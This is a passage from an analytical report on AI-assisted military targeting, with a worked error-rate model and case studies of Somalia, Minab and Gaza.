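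The Australian trainees could see whether a man held a rifle or a camera, but a reviewer can't tell from a photograph whether someone belongs to Hamas. When a system scores people by their phone records and contacts, a reviewer can check the score only by going through those records, which takes much longer than looking at an image.

The experiments with cadets were also short. Each West Point cadet made ten decisions in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. The American artillery targeter who clicked "accept" estimated that he could handle 80 targets an hour with Maven, so he would make ten decisions in seven and a half minutes and then keep going. None of the three military studies tested what happens after several hours or several hundred decisions, when people are tired and the software has been right many times in a row. The AI at West Point was wrong about half the time, which gave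 the cadets good reason to distrust it, whereas Lavender was right in 90 percent of cases, by the officers' account.

Nobody in these experiments had a quota or a superior who wanted more approvals, and cadets lost nothing by rejecting the AI's advice. Incentives seem to matter a good deal, according to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews experiments on AI advice. Nine of the experiments it covers found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who earn money by finishing many small tasks quickly and had no stake in the outcome. Experts doing tasks close to their real work showed much weaker bias or none.

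This suggests that soldiers, who know that lives are at stake, would be more careful than crowd workers, and the military studies are consistent with that. But an officer whose superiors judge him by the number of targets he delivers has some of the crowd worker's incentives. Israeli officers described this kind of pressure, but no experiment with soldiers has reproduced it.

Armies could test the effect of time pressure themselves during an exercise. Researchers could put known mistakes in the queues of working targeting teams over full shifts, give some teams a quota and more candidates than they can check, and count how many mistakes each team catches. Kahn's team suggests laboratory experiments with whole teams to study what happens when procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves.

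### Bias, or no other choice

Two officers might each approve a wrong name after 20 seconds. One has the afternoon free but doesn't open the file because he trusts the software. The other distrusts the software and would like to open the file, but he has 300 more names to clear before the aircraft leave. The log records the same click and review time for both, but only the first officer shows automation bias. The second approves the name because his workload leaves him no time to check it.

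An officer may also approve the software's list because commanders ordered it, without having any opinion of the software. The six Israeli officers described something close to this when they said the army had allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Because this was permission, not an order, they could have kept checking, but anyone who did would have fallen behind colleagues who didn't.

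Kahn's team draws this distinction too. They argue that if procedures call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures rather than with a biased operator. They also doubt the reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds to decide, and think the Israeli case mainly reflects the level of confidence in a target that commanders required before a strike. But reviewers could also have taken shortcuts, since a commander who accepts a one-in-ten error rate has less reason to require longer checks.

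Of these officers, only the overloaded one would open more files if he had more time. An officer under orders would keep working the same way until the order changed. Measuring review time would be useful, but it can't by itself show why a review was short.

An officer who trusts the software needs training, regular reports of its mistakes, and perhaps a rule that he record his own judgement before seeing the software's. In the alien experiment, hurried people who recorded their own judgement first followed 44 percent of poor recommendations, compared with 59 percent for those who didn't, but they took 14 seconds, or about a third, longer on each puzzle. The rule would also need adapting for a target queue, for instance by mixing in files the software hadn't flagged, so that a file's presence in the queue didn't reveal the software's judgement.

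None of this would help the overloaded officer, who already knows that he should check. He needs fewer candidate targets, more colleagues, or a rule that a candidate lapses if nobody reviews it in time. The rule requires no extra staff, but it means fewer approved targets, so a commander who wants more targets has a reason to prefer a training course.

A reviewer who had the time and authority to check a recommendation but didn't shares responsibility with those who trained him and built his software. If he had neither, more of the responsibility falls on whoever set the pace. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) goes further and argues that some decisions from the top in Gaza may be grossly reckless or intentional conduct rather than mistakes. Calling the outcome automation bias in such a case would make a commander's choice look like a subordinate's lapse. Commanders can also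 be wrongly blamed, because a reviewer who never tried to check can claim afterwards that he had no time.

People who accept a machine's recommendations because they lack time to check them may keep doing so once they have time. In the first alien experiment, people worked faster when there was a clock and largely kept that pace after it was removed. The experiment used five-minute puzzles, so it is weak evidence about how an army would behave. But if officers behave the same way, staff who stopped opening files in the first week of a war because they had no time might still not open them in the fifth, when there are fewer strikes and they have hours to spare.

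## Does a more accurate system make a short review safe?

When targeting software makes fewer mistakes, rushed reviewers let fewer through. Better software can make up for shorter reviews, but only while the number of target nominations doesn't grow too fast. A reputation for accuracy gives commanders a reason to let that number grow.

If the reviewers' hours stay the same, a tenfold rise in nominations cuts the average time per review to a tenth. This is true whether the software is right half the time or 99 times in 100, because accuracy affects only the number of mistakes there are to find.

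### A worked example

A simple model illustrates how the number of nominations, the software's accuracy and the review time combine. Its numbers don't come from any army.

wrong targets approved = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that review misses

Suppose the reviewers have a total of 1,000 minutes a day, divided equally among the nominations. The share of wrong targets they miss is exp(−t/10), where t is the minutes they spend on each nomination. They miss all of the wrong targets with no review time, 37 percent with 10 minutes each, and 14 percent with 20 minutes each.

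Suppose a command starts with 100 nominations a day, of which 10 percent are wrong. Reviewers spend 10 minutes on each and approve about 3.7 of the 10 wrong ones. The command then gets better software, with only 2 percent of nominations wrong, and raises the number to 1,000 a day. Reviewers now spend one minute on each and approve about 18 of the 20 wrong ones. A nomination is half as likely as before to become a wrongly approved target, but the daily number of wrongly approved targets has grown fivefold. To bring that number back to 3.7, the share of wrong nominations would have to fall to 0.4 percent, about a twenty-fifth of what it was at the start.

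| Nominations a day | Share wrong | Minutes each | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 18.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2% | 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2% | 1 | 1.8 |

Most of that 25-fold requirement comes from volume. The tenfold rise in nominations accounts for a factor of 10, and the shorter review for about 2.5. Even if review never caught anything, wrong approvals would double from 10 a day to 20.

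The result also depends on the reviewers' ability. Reviewers who worked five times as fast would let through fewer than 0.1 wrong targets a day at the start and about 12 after the change, so haste does the most damage where review used to work well. Some mistakes survive any review, like the outdated address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical study of office work, uses the same kind of curve but adds a minimum error rate to account for such mistakes. If review could never find 30 percent of the wrong targets, the total would rise from 5.6 to 18.7, and the share of wrong nominations would have to fall about 17-fold to cancel the increase.

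In the model, the remaining mistakes are no harder to spot than the old ones. That is probably too optimistic, because better software is likely to remove the obvious mistakes first. The model also leaves out what the commander gains. If review rejects none of the correct nominations, the command approves 980 real targets a day instead of 90, with 1.8 wrong ones for every 100 real ones instead of 4.1. Someone who cares about that ratio will consider the change a success.

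In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the same multiplication to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, but takes the other side. He argues that where a single mistake can do severe harm, the absolute number of failures is what matters, and that number rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. He hasn't fitted his theoretical model to data, but he cites research on patent examiners that supports one part of it. When promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

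### Demand can lower the threshold

A system's accuracy depends on its threshold. In the earlier example of software that scores vehicles by their likeness to a rocket launcher, 90 percent of the candidates were launchers at the high threshold and 50 percent at the low one. Of the 800 vehicles that the lower threshold added, only 320, or 40 percent, were launchers. If the reviewers in the model had 1,000 minutes for these candidates, then with the same software they would approve about 12 wrong vehicles at the high threshold and about 450 at the low one.

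A single accuracy figure mixes two things that psychologists call sensitivity and criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity as how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, and criterion as how much evidence the observer requires before calling something a target. Better training data can raise a program's sensitivity, but a demand for more targets relaxes its criterion, and can do so within hours. According to the officers, this happened in Gaza, where the army added names at a lower threshold and Lavender's 90 percent accuracy figure didn't cover them.

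The share of wrong nominations can also rise when the threshold stays the same. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of launchers and 1 percent of other vehicles. Among 500 launchers and 9,500 other vehicles, it flags 450 launchers and 95 others, so 17 percent of its nominations are wrong. After the force has destroyed 400 launchers, the program flags 90 launchers and the same 95 others, so just over half are wrong. A test from the first week of a campaign can therefore make the software look much better than it is in the fifth. By then, a commander who still wants 500 targets a day also has to lower the threshold.

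### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

When people search for something rare, as airport screeners and radiologists do, they miss a larger share of cases the rarer it is. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For someone reviewing an accurate system's nominations, the rare thing is a wrong nomination. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the share of target items people missed was four times as large when 1 percent of the bags contained one as when half did.

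Caruso's team combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required far more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but they could tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which often means that weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Target reviewers seldom get that feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker than in many laboratory studies.

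An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories came closer to target review. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for a T among shapes resembling an L, while a mock recognition program drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. The researchers warned participants that the program could be wrong. The analysis covered 208 people and compared versions of the program that were right between 50 and 95 percent of the time. People were more likely to accept a box around an L from the 95 percent program than from the 50 percent one, although they only had to look at the letter inside the box. But each person using the 95 percent program saw just two of these false alarms, and in a follow-up with 587 people the difference was too small to rule out chance. People's overall accuracy rose with the program's.

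In the worked example, review at one minute per nomination already misses 90 percent of the wrong targets, so making wrong targets rarer can hardly increase that share. Rarity does more damage to a careful review. With 100 nominations, 2 percent of them wrong, and 10 minutes for each, reviewers approve 0.7 wrong targets a day. If rarity doubled the share they miss, they would approve 1.5, still less than half of the original 3.7. The low-prevalence effect would reduce the gain from accuracy but not cancel it.

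Research on the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, weakens the case for longer reviews as a remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. That would help explain why waiting wasn't enough, since attention can also wander during a longer review.

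Planting known targets works better. Becker's team added 50 images containing targets to a run of 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which also contained targets. After each planted image, the team told people where the target was. People found more of the real targets, with almost no extra false alarms, but the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Many countries already require airport screening systems to insert fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A targeting unit could plant nominations that repeat the software's known mistakes, such as a family home labelled as a weapons store, provided it had a reliable way to stop them from reaching a pilot. A second reviewer may do as much good, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

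### A good record becomes a reason to check less

As software improves, reviewers find fewer errors, so checking looks like a worse use of people to a commander who is short of staff. In the worked example, a 10-minute check catches 63 percent of wrong targets. When 10 percent of nominations are wrong, a reviewer catches one about every 2 hours and 40 minutes of work. When 2 percent are wrong, that rises to about 13 hours, and at 0.4 percent to about 66 hours.

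Reviewers also notice when a system is rarely wrong, which can give them less reason to check it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon about workers who check an AI's output. It proves that if an employer pays only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Under the simplest schemes, the minimum payment rises tenfold when errors become ten times rarer. The paper's solution is again to plant errors and pay a bonus for finding them, so that the reward for effort depends on how many errors the employer plants. Armies don't pay officers by the correct target, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but an officer who is praised for being right has a similar reason to agree with a system that is usually right.

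Long queues make checking less attractive still. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each item, guesses how likely it is to be wrong, and checks it only if

suspected risk > cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

When work piles up, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so reviewers let more items pass without a check. This is a sensible response to overload, even for reviewers with no bias in favour of the machine. In the paper's model, a missed error comes back to the same team as extra work, which gives the team a reason to be careful. But when a house is bombed by mistake, the error rarely comes back to the person who approved the strike. Unless someone reports the result, that person may see almost no harm from missing an error.

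Scrutiny may fade after a single correct result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Right after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. If the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure, they fixed 1 of 11. These samples are too small to show how large the drop is.

However, some evidence suggests that reviewers would check a very accurate system too much. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than its reliability would justify.

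Checking less is reasonable when the error rate is low and people know the current rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial briefs written by AI. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures as that rate rose. They note that the test is not direct evidence about people. Target reviewers usually have only the system's past record, which staff may have compiled at a different threshold or when reviewers still removed many of the system's mistakes.

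### A known error rate against tired judgement

The best argument for short reviews is that the people who would otherwise make the decisions also make mistakes, and usually nobody measures how many. Some haven't slept, and some are angry or grieving, as B. suggested when he said he trusted Lavender more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Engineers can test a program on thousands of cases, publish its error rate and reduce it, but nobody can measure and reduce the effect of a grudge in the same way. If the program is wrong in 2 percent of cases and exhausted officers are wrong in 10 percent, having the officers do the work by hand would kill more of the wrong people.

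*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a military version of this argument. It treats judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue, overload and emotional stress. A commander who faces more threats than she can think through may decide better if she hands some of the analysis to a machine and saves her attention for the decisions that need it most. One of its examples is software that launches interceptors at incoming missiles.

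*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) mathematically models a worker who has limited capacity and decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker knows how good the AI is, the best response to a better AI is to spend less effort on each project and take on more of them, and total output rises. In a business that works this way, keeping reviews as long as before would be wasteful.

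The argument holds for targeting if the number of strikes stays under control. In the worked example, nominations are held at 100 a day and the new software is wrong 2 percent of the time. With a one-minute review of each nomination, 1.8 wrong targets a day get through, half as many as with the old software and a 10-minute review. If each nomination still got one minute, the command could raise the number to about 203 a day before it approved more wrong targets than at the start. At 1,000 a day the argument fails, unless the extra real targets are worth the extra wrong ones. Qi and Wang's model can't be used to judge whether they are, because it adds up the rewards of successful projects, while a wrong strike kills people who would otherwise have been left alone.

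Staff also need a recent error rate, measured at the threshold in use, for the mistake that matters. For example, they need to know how often the system is wrong about whether a person takes part in the fighting, not just whether he has some link to an armed group. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who overrate the AI reduce their own effort too much, and over some range a better AI then makes the total result worse. An average error rate can also hide a repeated mistake. A program that can't detect when a phone has changed hands will make that mistake throughout its list, and a short review that doesn't check for it will miss it every time.

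By default, Wood and Rebera would not use a system whose workings the user can't inspect. They would allow it when the commander would otherwise exhaust their capacity for judgement, has already tried simpler software and other people, and understands what mistakes the system might make. They argue for moving attention to the hardest decisions. Approving a strike on a person is often one of those, so their argument gives little support to a 20-second check.

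### Giving the saved minutes back to review

Software that takes over data handling could leave reviewers with far more time. Cukor estimated that analysts spent 3 percent of their time on analysis. If the 1,000 minutes of review in the worked example were that 3 percent, the staff would be spending another 32,000 minutes a day gathering data. If software did all of that work and the whole staff moved to review, each of the 1,000 nominations would get 33 minutes, and fewer than one wrong target a day would pass, compared with 3.7 at the start. The command could nominate ten times as many targets and still make fewer mistakes. Just to keep the total at 3.7, it would have to put about half of the saved time into review.

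Time saved on gathering data can go to a longer review only if the command keeps the people who used to gather it and they are also able to judge it. The U.S. Army's best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000. The Army is describing the saving as a smaller staff, and hours saved by cutting staff can't also be spent on review.

Better tools don't automatically make reviews more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display for people reviewing the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. A reviewer who saves time this way could look for evidence against the software's answer or move on to the next file, and someone has to decide in advance which to do.

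Continued growth in nominations would use up the saved time. Naito calculates that if the review workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. He therefore proposes a cap on the workload that an institution admits for review. His figure concerns civilian institutions, and nominations in a war can multiply within weeks. A military cap would limit the nominations entering the queue each day to the number that staff can check properly.

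### The same list, checked faster

Faster review doesn't have to lead to more strikes. American planners already cut their target lists at the point where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. If a force can strike only 100 targets a day, staff with faster review software can have an easier day or start later, with fresher intelligence. Naito exempts comparable cases from his warning, such as a fixed medical staff using AI to help with diagnosis, where the hospital controls the number of cases and better supervision may be able to keep up.

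The argument holds as long as something other than the speed of review limits the number of targets, such as the supply of bombs and aircraft or a narrow military aim. It no longer holds if the command finishes its list early and asks for another, as NATO did in Kosovo. Anyone with access to the records could check which is the case by comparing the number of nominations per day before and after review became faster.

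Striking a fixed list of targets faster can still be more dangerous, because early strikes can reveal mistakes in the rest of the list. Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings includes 50 homes, spread evenly through it, that the software mislabelled for the same reason, and the force needs three days to discover the first wrong strike and find the cause. At 100 strikes a day, it will have hit about 15 of the homes by then and can spare the other 35. If it strikes all 1,000 buildings on the first day, it will hit all 50 homes before it discovers the mistake.

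## Has a faster pace led to more civilian harm?

Civilian deaths in a campaign can rise because the force strikes more often, the average strike kills more civilians, or more strikes hit the wrong target. Published death tolls don't separate these causes. Longer reviews would mainly reduce mistaken strikes, and would do little to prevent civilian deaths that the commander had expected and accepted in a strike on the right target.

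### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, and The Intercept, an American news site, published a comparison of strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's software arrived there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Dividing the number of deaths by the number of strikes gives the deaths per strike.

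| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

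A larger share of strikes harmed civilians in the second period, but those strikes killed between two and three civilians on average in both periods. The military may have hit the wrong target more often, or commanders may have begun to accept strikes closer to civilians. The increase may also be due to chance, because the shares are based on about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and 31 in the second. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference this large would still occur about one time in four.

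Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He also names other changes from the same period, most importantly a change in the rules. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

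The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" column already includes strikes under them. If looser rules raised the death rate, the table understates their effect.

Evidence from other conflicts also suggests that the rules governing air strikes affect civilian harm. In Afghanistan, civilian deaths from international air strikes rose by about 330 percent from 2016 to 2019. Brown University's Costs of War project attributed the rise to a 2017 decision to relax the rules, according to The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020). Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries and also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm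 commanders may accept.

One strike from the "after" period was rushed. In April 2018 an American drone killed a woman and a child near the Somali town of El Buur. According to The Intercept (2023), which published the Pentagon's investigation, a secret task force spent months developing the target, then rushed the attack and mistook the two for one adult man. The investigators found that the task force had followed standard procedures. Extra minutes of review might have saved them, but the strike also took place under the looser rules, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

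The comparison also depends on which years it covers. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars' totals for whole presidencies, which show 67 strikes and ground operations with at least 59 civilian deaths under Bush and Obama, and 276 with at least 134 deaths in Trump's first term. By these counts, deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49. These totals are a worse test of the software because Trump's term began almost a year before Maven arrived, but they show how easily a different choice of years can reverse the trend.

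Other monitors count far fewer deaths. New America, a Washington policy institute, counts 6 to 31 civilian deaths from 219 strikes in Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). The number of strikes is uncertain too. According to an analysis in Hiiraan Online, Airwars' count of American strikes probably rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023 because other forces' strikes were wrongly attributed to the United States.

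### A car near Barisha

A case from Syria shows how Maven's recognition software can add a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said the men were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

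The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software worked as intended when it detected a vehicle, and people were then wrong about who was in it. They probably had little time to check, because a raid was under way 300 metres from the car. They might not have had to make a decision about the car at all if the software had not detected it.

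Manson also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school and its grounds in Minab. Trump at first blamed Iran, which does not have Tomahawks.

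Counts of the dead differ. A July letter from American senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175 people killed, including about 120 children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The senators wrote that, if the reports are true, these are the most civilian casualties the American military has caused in a single incident since 1991.

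Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously about a Pentagon investigation. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. According to Egypt Independent, an official later told CNN that the military needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since.

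The target record was years out of date. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst noted the change in 2019 but entered it in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database.

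CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had carried warnings that some Iranian records were old and needed another look. Three people familiar with the decisions said senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings, and two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" while staff rushed to build target lists. Those two said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

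With Maven's help, work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, according to Bloomberg's later account of the investigation, as reported in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. This work included checking whether each target suited the operation's aims. Some staff at Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. None of the specialists responsible for limiting civilian harm looked at the site.

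### Was there time to look again?

The military had ample time to correct one record in the seven years after the analyst's note, but much less in the last days before the war. The order for a large air assault came in late February, and officials said the scale and speed of the campaign left less time to finish target checks. But Washington set the staff's deadline when it decided when the campaign would start and how many targets to hit on the first day.

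The check that could have saved the school was also fairly short. If it took ten minutes to open a recent satellite image of a target and compare it with the record, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 14 people could do in one 12-hour shift. Working the same shifts, Central Command's former ten-person team on civilian harm could have finished in a day and a half, while one person would have needed two weeks. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica's investigation, reports that officials had cut the team to one person, though they later refilled a few posts.

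More review time would have been more useful at Minab than in Belgrade in 1999, where checking the same databases again would have repeated the mistake. The school in Minab had a website and a playground visible from above. A reviewer would still have had to look beyond the target record to find them, and the warnings about old records were a reason to do so.

### Stale records or fast software?

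Many people who have studied the strike blame outdated databases and a hurried institution more than AI. Considerable evidence supports this view. The record was already wrong years before the war, and there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The same record could have misled an analyst working entirely by hand.

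Some targeting experts want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

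But software can contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning. If the reports are right, Maven let staff prepare a list in minutes, and some of them relied on a program to find old intelligence when it wasn't doing so. A slower process might have repeated the error, but it would have given people more chances to notice it. New alerts would help only if commanders acted on them, and CNN's sources say the commanders already had alerts.

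Minab is therefore good evidence that haste can contribute to a mistaken strike, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and nobody outside the military has examined the others, so we can't calculate an error rate.

Independent findings have so far dealt more with responsibility than with pace. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

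### Gaza: deaths that commanders had accepted

In Gaza, the pace of strikes and the limits on civilian deaths changed within the same few weeks. The magazines +972 and Local Call, using Gaza Health Ministry figures, reported that about 15,000 Palestinians were killed in the first six weeks. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first five weeks, so roughly one person died per target. The death count includes fighters and people who weren't killed by strikes, such as those who died in ground combat. After 14 months the ministry's count had reached 45,000, more than half of them women and children, according to The Washington Post. The ministry doesn't separate civilians from combatants, and the Israeli military says its data is unreliable.

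Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Officers told +972 that the limit in the recent war was 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and soldiers' testimony collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence supports this. The change is larger than the difference between these figures, because an army would normally accept fewer civilian deaths for a junior militant than for a senior one.

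A strike can kill 15 civilians within such a limit without anyone having made a mistake. A soldier told the Post that his colleagues used photographs of people inside their homes to find the ones Lavender had flagged. He said that some of the other people in the photographs may have been relatives, and that commanders accepted they would die too. The matches seemed accurate, so a longer check of the target's identity would have confirmed the match without protecting the relatives.

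Targeting software and looser limits on civilian deaths can also increase each other's effect on civilian harm. A limit of 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant allows far more deaths in total if a program lists tens of thousands of men than if analysts can find only a few dozen. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, similarly told the Post that a lower bar for civilian casualties, combined with faster targeting and doubts about accuracy, produces a higher death count.

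The Israeli military disputes that its use of AI endangers lives. "If anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage", it told the Post, and said they had made the human-led process more accurate. This could be true of an individual strike, since a commander with a better estimate of who is in a building may wait or use a smaller bomb. Total deaths could still rise if the tools supply ten times as many targets. To support its claim, the military would have to compare similar strikes with and without the tools, under the same limits, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

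Supporters of faster targeting also argue that it shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the sooner Israel destroys an enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer its casualties. If he is right, faster strikes could cause more casualties per day but fewer in total. Nobody knows how long a slower campaign would have taken, so the fact that the war had lasted 14 months when he said this doesn't refute him.

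### Records that would separate the causes

Totals alone are not enough to judge whether a faster pace has led to more civilian harm. Suppose 100 strikes kill 39 civilians, the average in Somalia before Maven, and deaths per 100 strikes then rise to 52, the later rate.

| | Mistaken strikes | Civilians killed in them | Civilians killed in the other strikes | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
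| At first | 5 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Later, if review gets worse | 8 | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| Later, if commanders accept more deaths | 5 | 20 | 32 | 52 |

An outside monitor would see the same total in the last two rows. Better review could undo the increase in the second row, but undoing the increase in the third would require a stricter limit on civilian deaths.

To tell the cases apart, investigators would need to know for each strike how many civilians the staff expected to kill, what limit applied, and whether the people hit were the intended targets. To connect mistakes with haste, they would also need the time each reviewer spent, the age of the newest evidence the reviewer opened, and any warning attached to the file. Senator Tim Kaine sought part of this information in a July 2026 letter asking the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and how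 the military reviews a target after someone raises one (Senator Kaine's office, 2026).

Researchers could test the effect of a faster pace by comparing similar targets that reached reviewers on busy and quiet days under the same rules. If there were more mistaken strikes on the busy days, workload would be the most likely reason. Comparing long reviews with short ones would be misleading because staff tend to spend longer on difficult targets, such as a flat in a crowded street, and strikes on those targets may kill more civilians however careful the review.

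Records of AI's role would need more detail where AI is used in almost every strike. For Somalia in 2018, noting whether Maven had helped with each strike would have allowed a comparison between strikes with and without it. Such a note would be of little use for Iran, where Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Those records would have to show whether the software found the target, summarised the intelligence or only carried the request to the commander. General statements that AI was used don't provide this detail. After strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets, Airwars reports, but the Pentagon later could not say whether AI had played a part in the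 civilian deaths.

Investigators would also need a reliable count of the dead. The United States has confirmed 5 civilian deaths from its operations in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 that the military has confirmed or at least two credible sources have reported, and 244 to 407 if it includes every local allegation. Investigators could learn almost nothing about the effect of shorter reviews from only five deaths, even if they had perfect logs of review time.

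## Do law and military rules set a minimum time for review?

No treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target, and no public military rule appears to set one. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is "feasible" to check a target. Lawyers can read that word in two ways when a commander has chosen to hurry. The United States has detailed rules for weapons that select their own targets, but those rules don't cover software that recommends targets to a person.

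### What Article 57 requires

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to limit harm to civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations.

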